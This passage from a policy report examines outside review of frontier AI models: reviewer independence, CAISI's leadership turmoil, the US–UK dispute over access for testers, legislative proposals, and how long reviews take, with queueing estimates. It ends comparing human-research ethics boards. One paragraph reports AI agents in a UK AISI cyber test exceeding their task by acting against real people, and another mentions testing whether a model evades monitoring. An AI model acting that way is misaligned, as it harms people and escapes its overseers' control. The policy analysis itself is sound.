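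Almost every outside reviewer has trouble finding qualified staff without ties to the companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and so did Paul Christiano, the first head of AI safety at the US institute. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on a policy blueprint that OpenAI published in June, Khan (2026) considers this revolving door close to unavoidable because very few people outside the companies have the expertise. Khan proposes rules on when staff must step aside, barriers around conflicts of interest, and waiting periods before staff can change sides. OpenAI's blueprint recommends bringing experienced researchers into government for short stints but does not mention any of these safeguards.

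Khan also recommends rotating paid auditors and having someone other than the developer select them. Rotation requires a pool of qualified firms, which in Khan's view does not meaningfully exist yet. If there were only three firms, a developer that had to change auditors every two years would run out of new ones after six years.

### What outside reviewers did for three releases

The outside tests of GPT-6 Astra had little visible effect on its release. OpenAI deserves credit for not using the milder results from the security laboratory Irregular to argue for a lower rating, but it released the model before UK AISI had time to test whether Astra would evade monitoring when working as an agent. We also can't learn much from this case about how reviewers behave under pressure, because there is no public evidence that any of them had to defend a finding against the company's wishes.

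Outsiders had a larger effect on Fable 5. The testers Anthropic had invited did not stop the launch, but Amazon's researchers found the technique that led to the shutdown. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and would fail any ordinary test of independence, yet it reported the problem. A conflict of interest is a reason to check a reviewer's work, but it doesn't always stop the reviewer from reporting problems, and a reviewer with no conflicts can still miss them.

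The public knows of CAISI's favourable verdict on Fable's safeguards only from Anthropic, the company that CAISI was examining.

UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes Anthropic's announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Fable 5.1 has the same weights, and the British testers could use it like anyone else once it was public, but its stricter safeguards block many of the requests that testers of dangerous capabilities most need to make.

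### Who runs CAISI

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has run the center on an acting basis since then.

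Two White House officials have meanwhile gained influence over the centre. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes these details to The Information. A White House official said the move was planned because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department and because the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

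The Associated Press reported four weeks later that the White House had asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. The story relied on two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but replied with a general statement that President Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned his council of science advisers to write a report on risks.

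Critics fear that political staff could alter or soften the centre's findings to please the industry, though no published evidence shows that this has happened. Others told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre needs the money. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, while Sexton puts it at $15 million.

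A reviewing body can answer to a senior official and still be independent. OpenAI's blueprint, which Khan reproduces, recommends that CAISI's director report to the commerce secretary or another cabinet-level official, so that other agencies take the centre seriously. The change is more worrying here because the reporting line is informal and the centre has stopped publishing its assessments. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped. Without published results, outsiders can't compare CAISI's findings with what the developer reported and what officials later decided, so they couldn't tell if someone had softened a finding.

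### The dispute over UK AISI

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Stan traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads. If the October plan went ahead, Cairncross would help supervise the US testers, and his office would also influence when UK AISI could start testing.

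A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". UK AISI had tested Fable 5 and Astra before their releases earlier in the year. That testing is consistent with the official's statement only if US agencies had tested those models first, or if officials had not enforced the policy.

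A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House didn't reply. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute hadn't had access to Anthropic's model. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also included the administration's explanation about securing US systems.

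The request lasted less than three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. The Straits Times published the Reuters story, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters had no immediate response from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic. The public knows of both the request and the reversal through the press, so it is hard to say exactly what the companies may now share, or when.

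The US government had a reasonable case for a head start, because a model that can break into hardened systems is dangerous in anyone's hands, and a government may want to repair its own networks before more people get access. But that only justifies a head start of a stated length. With an open-ended request, the US government can decide whether the British test a model before release or after it, when it is too late to influence the launch.

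UK AISI is valuable partly because American officials can't edit its reports or dismiss its director. British ministers could also press it to soften its findings, but they are unlikely to want the same changes as American officials at the same time. The September request showed that withholding a model can bypass this independence. Anthropic never gave UK AISI Mythos 5.1, so the US government did not need to influence its findings. The voluntary Seoul commitments gave UK AISI no right to demand access.

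### Anthropic's proposal

In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic proposes a law that would require large developers to engage at least one qualified outside evaluator regularly, starting within six months of enactment. The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer, and its reviewers could not have major conflicts of interest. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and system cards, test the developer's most capable models, and get reasonable answers to its questions about risks and safeguards.

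Anthropic's proposal gives the evaluator the most freedom to publish. The evaluator would have to publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, covering whether the analysis was rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate and whether the evaluator disagreed with any key claim. It would have to protect confidential material but could otherwise publish what it liked, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review. OpenAI demanded approval of the text of METR's GPT-5 report, which a developer could not do under such a rule.

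Choosing and paying the evaluator are harder problems. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek the least demanding and most lenient evaluators. A government agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. Developers could pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on one company's fees. Rules could also require evaluators to disclose their funding, shareholdings, board seats and past employment, and to wait before taking a job with a developer.

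Random assignment directly addresses evaluators' incentive to please the developer. Suppose six evaluators are qualified to review Heron, an invented model. If the developer chooses among them, each knows that a harsh report will probably lose it the next contract. If an agency draws the name at random instead, a harsh report doesn't reduce the evaluator's chance of future work, but a careless one does because it lowers the evaluator's rating. The scheme needs several good evaluators and an agency that can recognise rigour. Anthropic admits that a mature group of evaluators does not exist yet, and it presents the ratings and the random draw as options.

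#### How Anthropic would let a government block a model

Anthropic wants some way to block or deter dangerous releases but leaves the design open. In one version, an agency would look for four kinds of violation:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations
- the evaluator was not qualified or not disinterested enough
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access
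- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place

The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from deploying more covered models until it corrected the violation, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could make the agency go to court for these remedies, with a faster process for imminent dangers. They could also require the agency to treat equally capable models alike.

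Treating a lack of time or access as a violation is the best idea on the list. Today an evaluator that gets three days with a model can only complain afterwards. Under this rule the developer would have a reason to offer more time and access, because a rushed evaluation could put its next release at risk.

Another of Anthropic's suggested limits would let the agency act only on the listed violations, never on its own assessment of the risk. If both the developer and a qualified, well-informed evaluator called a model safe, officials who disagreed could do nothing. Anthropic had good reason to want this limit, which would prevent a repeat of the Fable 5 order. But a developer with a friendly evaluator would have little to fear from the government, so a lawmaker who adopted this limit should also adopt random assignment of evaluators.

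### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would create a system of private reviewers called independent verification organisations, licensed by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The bill would require a developer of frontier models to retain one if the developer took in more than $5 billion over the previous three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. LegiScan's *US HB9925*, a bill-tracking page, listed the bill in September as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

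The bill requires the developer to give the verifier timely access, on request, to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier's report must describe any material limits on what it saw. The verifier reports at least every six months and sends its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate the wording before the government sees it. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. Officials who think the developer has redacted too much can ask the under secretary to review the redactions.

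The rules on money are weaker. The developer chooses a licensed verifier and, as Sexton notes, pays it. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry, but the bill leaves the details of conflicts of interest and funding to regulations. The bill is more specific about a separate annual audit, which checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Lawmakers could easily apply both rules to verifiers.

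Supporters expect competition and the threat of losing a licence to keep verifiers honest. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, likes that the bill does not write one testing method into law and lets competing verifiers improve theirs. Policy Gradients, a newsletter that also backs the bill, argues that private specialists have more capacity than the Commerce Department. Competition will improve the tests if customers want better ones, but the customers are the developers, who may prefer a quick and lenient verifier.

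The threat of losing its licence is the main check on a verifier. The under secretary must revoke the licence if models that the verifier approved turn out not to be acceptably safe. A verifier can keep its licence if it had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate remedy, and the failure came from the developer's inaction. This gives verifiers a strong reason to write problems down. But the bill also shields them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so a verifier that was merely careless would lose its licence after a disaster but face little other penalty.

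Verifiers would also have wide discretion. The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Honest experts could disagree widely about the benefits of a model like Heron, and a verifier that wanted to please its client could assume they were large.

#### The 72-hour report

If a verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The 72 hours begin only when the verifier reaches that conclusion, so it could spend weeks studying worrying results before the deadline applied. The developer would not have to delay the release in the meantime.

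The secretary may then suspend or restrict the model, including its development and internal use, but doesn't have to. The secretary must consult the under secretary but can overrule the advice, and can also act without a referral. Sexton objects that leaving the decision to the secretary delays enforcement and exposes it to politics. Sexton also says private verifiers will find it harder than an agency would to get classified information.

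The bill limits the secretary in ways the June 2026 order did not. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary makes a new finding. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can get an expedited hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe. That would make another sudden shutdown harder, though officials might still justify one on other grounds, such as foreign intelligence.

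### Separating the standard from the assessment

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director helps build the classified test of cyber capability and decides which models exceed its threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to combining these roles because it leaves no qualified outsider able to catch the agency's mistakes. If the NSA wrote a test that missed an important kind of attack, the same people would apply the test and not notice the omission.

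The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. It names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money and have no stake in whether the NSA labels a given model as covered. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they approve cloud computing services after outside assessors have done the technical work.

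The plan would make assessors more independent of developers than either Anthropic's proposal or the FRONTIER Act would, but not independent of the government. The centres already work for the agencies whose test they would be checking, so a centre that found the NSA's threshold badly designed would be criticising a customer. Publishing its view would help, but much of the work would be classified. The department that would appoint the centres also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year.

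The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get covered models early. Published criteria would be useful even without the new assessors, because a company could see why officials had denied it early access, and outsiders could see whether officials had treated a rival differently.

### Government testing for about five developers

Khan questions whether the United States needs a private industry of assessors. Governments usually certify private assessors when they have too many products to examine themselves, as with cloud services. Only about five companies build frontier models in the United States, so a government body could examine the models directly. Khan thinks this might be faster to set up and harder for the industry to capture. The government body would not depend on fees from the companies it assesses, and the work would stay close to the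 classified information that only the government has.

The weakness of this argument is that five developers can release many models, as OpenAI did with the GPT-6 family in the autumn of 2026. Khan concedes that the volume could grow as versions and internal uses multiply, and that a mix of public and private assessors may be reasonable.

Money is a smaller obstacle than it looks. Testing a finished model costs much less than training one, so the main costs are secure computers and experts whom AI companies would pay far more. Khan reads an early draft of the House legislation as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Sexton asks for at least that much. This would be roughly seven to ten times the centre's present budget, depending on which budget figure is right, but small for companies that spend billions a year on computing.

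A government tester can also lose its independence if the companies it tests help shape its methods. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI work with developers, using measurements they supply, to develop ways of measuring how fast AI is improving itself. Khan warns that whoever defines such a benchmark decides in practice what counts as dangerous, even if the law around it is neutral. CAISI needs the companies' help because they have much of the expertise, but it could still publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep control of the final wording.

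CAISI's recent history is the best argument against relying on a government tester alone. In 2026 it lost two directors, stopped publishing and came under closer White House control, without any change in the law. A private evaluator with a legal right to access and publication would have been harder to silence. Congress could have CAISI test every frontier model and also have a randomly assigned private evaluator publish its own review, with developers paying for both through a common levy. This would cost more and duplicate some work, but a developer would have to win over two reviewers with different paymasters, and an official who wanted to suppress a finding would have to do so at both.

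## How long review takes and what happens when time runs out

Even an independent, well-informed reviewer can miss a danger if they have only a few days with the model before launch. Outside testers' access before release has ranged from several months to none. In 2026, there were political disputes in Washington over how long reviews should last and what a developer may do when time runs out.

### How long testers have had

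OpenAI gave testers about six months with GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, the Financial Times reported in April 2025. One tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities had emerged only after two months. In May 2024, OpenAI compressed its main safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week, according to the Washington Post. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. By April 2025, some testers of its o3 model had less than a week. These accounts rely on unnamed people and cover different groups of testers, so they show a steep fall but don't measure it precisely.

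The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) has figures for several later models, mostly from developers' answers to a survey.

| Model | Longest continuous access for any outside tester | What testers received |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 | Early versions and launch candidates |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 | A preview version with the safety filters off |
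| Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | A version without safety training or filters |

These are the longest periods, so other testers of the same model may have had only a few days. xAI reported the most time for Grok 4 but did not name its evaluators, so nobody can ask them how they used it. UK AISI received an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before launch. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

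OpenAI's outside testers finished evaluating GPT-5 only after OpenAI was already using it widely within the company. Their tests could still influence the public release, but came too late to affect the decision on internal use.

Accounts of 2026 releases are vaguer. Anthropic wrote that outsiders had attacked Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI had run short of time on Astra, but not how much time it had. The company announced on 7 August that it would ask government agencies to test the model and released it on 3 September, so UK AISI had less than four weeks if it started only after the announcement.

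### Calendar time, working time and early versions

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has the most useful benchmark. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example, not a fixed minimum, of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and test methods. Testers need this time to design or adapt a test, debug it, run it and analyse the results. The figure applies to a developer's own testers as well as outsiders. GPT-5's outside testers had at most three weeks, or 15 business days.

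The European benchmark of 20 business days is four calendar weeks. A 30-day window has about 21 business days, so a government tester could just meet the benchmark if it started on the first day and nothing went wrong. A 14-day window has 10 business days, and a 90-day window has about 64.

Testers also can't always make full use of the time they have access. Google and xAI gave outside testers higher limits than ordinary customers, but still capped how many requests they could send per minute or how much text they could process per day. If a test of Heron needs 40 million tokens and the developer allows 2 million a day, the test takes 20 days however many people the tester employs. A bug found on day 15 may mean starting again. A tester can also lose a week to security clearances or a broken test environment.

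Developers can give testers more time by handing over an early version, but further training may make the released model more capable or change how it behaves. A claim that outsiders had five weeks with Heron means little unless the developer also states how much of that time they spent with the released version.

A waiting period can be tied to an exact version of a model. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that developers file a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, with an auditor. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90. The developer could keep training the model during the wait, and the auditor could approve early use in an emergency.

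This proposal sets a minimum time for review, whereas most proposed deadlines limit how long the reviewer can take. A developer would therefore gain nothing by rushing its testers. But a developer that changes its model daily would have to wait again before using each new version, even if the change was trivial.

### From 90 days to 30

A draft executive order of May 2026 would have allowed the US government up to 90 days with a covered model. President Trump planned to sign it on 21 May. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advised the president, all spoke to Trump that morning or the evening before. Trump called off the signing. On 2 June, he signed an almost identical order that allowed the government up to 30 days instead.

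Companies and Sacks had argued that 90 days was too burdensome for such a fast-moving industry, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. But executives at several of the largest companies told officials that models were becoming more powerful and the White House could not put off an order forever. Trump approved 30 days because he felt enough of the industry would accept it, not because of an estimate of how long the tests take.

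BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, wrote that some industry officials had pushed for a shorter review of 14 days. Tech Jacks Solutions traces the figure to a single CNN report and considers it a bargaining position meant to protect companies' release calendars. Two weeks might be enough to rerun an established test on a new model, but it is half the European benchmark for designing, running and analysing a test.

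#### The case for a long window

Some dangers take a long time to find, as GPT-4's testers learned. annawang expects this to get worse, because problems with long tasks, memory or large groups of agents are hard to trigger in a short test. If Heron can work on a task for 20 days, a tester with 30 days can watch it finish only one such task. Officials also wanted time to find and repair weaknesses in important systems before the model reached more people. Hospitals and local utilities usually take more than a month to patch their software.

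On the other hand, *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that 90 days is longer than a product cycle. A developer with a new model every six weeks would have its third ready before it could release the first. A technology industry source also asked Axios whether companies could share a model with allied governments' testers while the US government had it. The White House's request about UK AISI in September showed that this worry was reasonable even with a shorter window.

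Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that Sacks has also argued for speed on the grounds that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China". Ninety days would be a third to a half of that lead. But a developer would lose the whole 90 days only if it stopped work while it waited. If it kept training its next model, it would lose sales and customer feedback, but much less of its technical lead.

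#### Whether 30 days is enough, or really 30 days

Sacks called the shorter window a "game changer" that lets developers take part "without delaying new model releases", according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). The shorter window avoids delays only if the government tests the model while the developer is still doing its own tests. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's briefing, advises customers to prepare for possible delays. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought the order "gets the balance right", according to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*.

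Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, doubted that the review was worth having and asked what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. They probably can't do much to the model itself, but they can protect their own networks against it and tell the developer about weaknesses in its safeguards. Ball's question is harder to answer for a danger such as biological weapons, because there is no software to patch.

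The whole process may also take longer than 30 days. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst quoted in the LessWrong essay, notes that the order sets no firm deadline for officials to decide whether a model is covered, or to advise on which trusted partners may have it afterwards. If the decision took three weeks and the advice took two, a developer would wait 65 days in total, including the 30-day review. The process is voluntary, so the developer could withdraw, but few would want to after the Fable 5 shutdown.

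### A queue of five developers

Suppose five developers each release a covered model every six weeks, which makes about 43 reviews a year. The average number of reviews under way is the number that start per day multiplied by the days each one takes. Five reviews start every 42 days, so if each takes 30 days, the average is 5 ÷ 42 × 30, or about 3.6.

An agency that can run three reviews at once completes about 36 a year. If developers may release a model when the agency misses its deadline, seven models a year, or about one in six, are released without review. The table varies the length of the review and the share of releases that the rules exempt, while keeping the agency's capacity at three reviews at once.

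| Length of each review | Average under way if all are reviewed | Unreviewed, no exemptions | Unreviewed, half exempt | Unreviewed, three quarters exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.7 | None | None | None |
| 30 days | 3.6 | 16% | None | None |
| 60 days | 7.1 | 58% | 16% | None |
| 90 days | 10.7 | 72% | 44% | None |

The percentages leave out exempt releases, which nobody planned to review.

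At 30 days, the agency could catch up by exempting one release in six or by shortening each review to 25 days. At 90 days, it would have to exempt nearly three quarters of releases. A long review therefore makes sense only for a few models. Sacks took a similar view of the order, which he understood to cover a big step in cyber capability, such as Mythos, but not a version update such as Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8. The LessWrong essay argues against this that 4.8 was substantially better at cyberattack than 4.7. An agency that exempts such updates still needs to track their combined effect on capability.

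The table is too optimistic, because it assumes that releases arrive at even intervals. Suppose instead that they arrive at random and that a model goes unreviewed if all three teams are busy when it arrives. Telephone engineers use a formula for this problem, the Erlang loss formula, to work out how many callers find every line engaged. With an average load of 3.57 reviews and three teams, the share turned away is

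(3.57³ ÷ 6) ÷ (1 + 3.57 + 3.57² ÷ 2 + 3.57³ ÷ 6) ≈ 41%.

If models can wait for a free team, the share the agency misses falls between 16% and 41%. With a fourth team, the agency could complete 48 reviews a year, which is more than its average workload, but it would still miss 27% of models if they couldn't wait. It would need seven teams to get below 5%. If a legislature funds the agency only for its average workload, the agency will therefore miss many deadlines, because it needs spare teams to handle busy months.

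Six weeks between releases is a plausible assumption. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, counted the model that Google released on 18 November 2026 as its fourth in seven weeks. At that pace, Google would release about 30 models a year, and reviewing each for 30 days would keep two or three teams busy. Someone would also have to check whether each model met the threshold for review, though many might not.

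#### How CAISI compares

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. According to NIST, these included some models that were still unreleased at the time. The total averages about two evaluations a month since the first agreements in August 2024, while the five developers in the example would need nearly four a month. This is only a rough guide to CAISI's capacity, because the total covers work both before and after release, and a two-day test may count the same as a six-week one.

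IFP, a think tank, also reports that CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million. If CAISI spent all of it on the 43 reviews, it would have about $350,000 for each. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it needs nearly $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which would raise that to about $2.3 million. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill to give the centre a basis in law, would add only a little money, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes.

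A reviewer can also lose capacity suddenly. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had exceeded what their task allowed by acting against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It resumed most evaluation activity around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026). The pause was sensible, but all five developers in the example would release a new model during any six-week pause. An agency that relies on one laboratory or test environment needs a plan for when it is unavailable.

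### When the reviewer misses the deadline

When a review misses its deadline, automatic release exposes the public to extra risk, while automatic refusal delays the developer and its customers.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law would let a developer release a model if the government's review missed its deadline. Once CAISI had enough staff and skill, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test their capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Congress would set the deadline, and if CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty". OpenAI applies much the same rule to its own Safety Advisory Group, which cannot delay a launch by withholding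 its advice.

Khan objects that such a review constrains developers least when the agency is busiest. In the example, seven models escape review each year because they arrived when the agency was busy, not because they were the safest. A developer could take advantage of this by submitting a model just after two rivals had submitted theirs. A missed deadline also weakens the rest of OpenAI's plan, which relies heavily on developers having to publish CAISI's findings. If CAISI hasn't finished its review, there may be no findings to publish. Khan adds that the remaining safeguard, liability for severe harm, can't undo a catastrophe.

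The blueprint does leave developers one reason to complete a late review. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems on government devices unless they have gone through a recognised safety evaluation. A company that sells to the government would probably want CAISI to finish its review, but one that sells only to the public would have less reason to.

Defenders of automatic release reply that an agency should not be able to block a model by doing nothing. If it could, officials would never have to give reasons, and a company would have no decision to challenge. Officials could stall a developer they disliked, and a legislature could stop all releases by cutting the agency's budget. The LessWrong essay warns that the government could deliberately delay releases even under the voluntary order. Khan accepts that there is value in not putting a single government censor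 between a company and its customers.

OpenAI also argues that CAISI should not be the only tester. Under the blueprint, developers could share models with outside evaluators before or during the government's review, so a model might still be tested if the government missed its deadline. But OpenAI doesn't make outside testing a condition of release. Lawmakers could allow release after a missed deadline only if another qualified evaluator had finished testing the model, which would address much of Khan's objection without giving CAISI a veto.

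#### A limited extension

As a compromise, Khan proposes giving the agency either enough money to keep up or a time-limited extension when it falls behind. An extension needs a fixed length and a limit on how many times the agency can use it. Requiring a written reason and any results so far would also help prevent officials from extending every review out of habit.

An extension helps with a busy month but not with a permanent staff shortage. In the example, the agency finishes a review every ten days on average and falls behind by seven reviews a year. If late models waited their turn, the wait would reach 30 days after about five months. From then on, a 30-day extension would run out before the agency could finish reviewing a newly submitted model. Congress would then face the same choice between release and refusal, after a longer delay. A lawmaker who wants to rely on extensions should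 make the agency publish how often it uses them, since a rising number would show that it needs more staff.

Under Anthropic's June proposal, a developer that gave the evaluator too little time would be committing a violation. But the main penalty is a bar on further models, so a dangerous model that received only a three-day review could stay in use unless the agency sought the stronger remedies meant for extreme cases.

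| Arrangement | Time allowed | If the review is unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days of government access | The developer may go ahead |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A deadline that Congress would set | The developer may release without penalty |
| Khan's compromise | The same, with a limited extension | The model waits until the extension ends |
| Anthropic's proposal | Enough for a sound evaluation | The developer may face fines or a bar on further models |
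| EU code | At least 20 business days for most tests | The developer must provide adequate time, but needs no regulator's approval |
| China | No reliable public figure | The service waits for the regulator |
| annawang's proposal | A minimum of 10 to 90 days | The developer waits out the minimum |

Under the EU code, a developer that searches early and still can't find a qualified outside evaluator may go ahead without one. It must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is better than treating the missing evaluation as a pass, but the developer decides how much the uncertainty matters.

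### Saving time without weakening the test

An agency with too few staff needs to save time in ways that reduce its reviewers' work, not in ways that only shorten the developer's wait.

Earlier access mainly shortens the developer's wait. Suppose testers spend the first 15 of their 20 business days building and debugging their tests on an early version of Heron, and the last five testing the version the developer plans to release. The developer waits one week at the end instead of four, but the testers are still busy for four weeks, so the queue is no shorter. The testers need to be able to ask for more time if the two versions give noticeably different results. A hash would let them confirm that the last model they tested is the one released.

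Paperwork can start even earlier. Levi and colleagues advise developers to arrange security clearances and rules for protecting confidential information in advance. If this normally takes a week, doing it beforehand gives testers five more working days in a 30-day window without delaying anyone.

Reviewers can also work at the same time, so that two 30-day reviews take 30 days instead of 60. OpenAI's blueprint explicitly allows this. It is less clear whether the executive order does, because the government gets access before "other trusted partners". The LessWrong essay warns that this could shut out UK AISI, METR or companies' security teams in the meantime.

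Reusing old results reduces the work, and the EU code allows it for models that are similarly safe or safer. But a mistake in the first review passes to every model that relied on it. To address this, if the earlier model loses its status as a safe reference, the code gives the developer six months to find another suitable one or fully assess the newer model. Six months is a long time when a model may have several successors by then, so a shorter limit would make sense for the most dangerous capabilities.

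Automated tests also save staff time, especially in deciding which models need a full review. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted in the LessWrong essay, suggests that the NSA build a private benchmark and a portal where anyone could submit a model to run against it. Developers could quickly learn whether a model was likely to be covered, without seeing the questions. Someone still has to read the results, because a model may score badly when the test software fails or the model refuses to answer. The EU code asks developers to give testers the engineering support to find such errors. A benchmark also cannot fully replace experiments in which people try to do something dangerous with the model's help.

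Staged release lets a small group use the model while the review continues. If CAISI had not finished reviewing Heron after 30 days, the developer could give vetted security teams access and wait for the result before releasing it to everyone. This would suit a limited extension well, because the developer would get some customers and the agency would get more time and evidence from real use. Staged release offers much less protection if the danger comes from the model acting on its own, because a vetted user can lose control of it too. For an open-weight model, staged release works only if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers until the review is over.

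## Ethics review of human research and its delays

Medical researchers have argued about slow reviewers, duplicate reviews and exemptions for low-risk work since the 1970s. In the United States, no federal rule limits how long an ethics board may take to approve a study. Researchers have measured the delays many times, but hardly anyone has measured the harm that boards prevent, so it is hard to judge whether review is worth the wait.

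### Why ethics boards exist

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis near Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed. It did not tell them what they had, and it kept them from getting penicillin after that became the standard treatment in the 1940s. The study ended only after a journalist exposed it. Government scientists had published results for decades, but almost no other doctors objected.

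In 1974, Congress required institutions that receive federal money for research on people to have review boards. A commission set up under the same law published the Belmont Report in 1979. Its principles were that researchers should respect people's choices, protect their welfare, and share the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the current rules, known as the Common Rule, on 18 June 1991. Fifteen other agencies adopted them at the same time, according to the Federal Register. HHS revised the rules in January 2017. They cover research that these agencies conduct or fund. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has similar rules for the trials it oversees, whoever pays for them. A privately funded survey can fall outside both sets of rules, though many universities send such surveys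 to their ethics boards anyway.

The UK has no single equivalent. Regulations cover drug trials, while other laws and National Health Service (NHS) policy cover most other health research. The committees belong to a national system, run in England by the Health Research Authority, rather than to the hospital or university that wants to do the study. A researcher normally needs only one committee's opinion for the whole country. American boards developed within individual institutions, which caused much of the duplication described below.

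### The three tiers

| Tier | Example | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | An anonymous survey of adults | Usually the board's staff, who check that it fits an exemption |
| Expedited | A study that takes small blood samples from healthy adults | The chair or an experienced member |
| Full board | A trial of a new drug | A majority of the members, at a meeting |

Whether a study goes to a lower tier or the full board depends largely on whether it poses only "minimal risk". A study meets this standard if its likely harm or discomfort is no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine medical or psychological examinations. To get expedited review, a new study must also be a type of research on a government list. The eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018), an online copy of the Common Rule, also allows expedited review of minor changes to a study that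 a board has already approved.

"Expedited" refers to the review procedure, which isn't necessarily quick. One person can approve the study or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it. This is a sensible safeguard for the researcher against a single cautious reviewer.

The revised Common Rule presumes that a study on the list has minimal risk unless the reviewer finds otherwise. For FDA-regulated studies, the reviewer must find and document that the risk is minimal, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2019) explained when the revision took effect. A hospital whose study falls under both sets of rules must meet the stricter one.

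### Who sits on a board and what it can do

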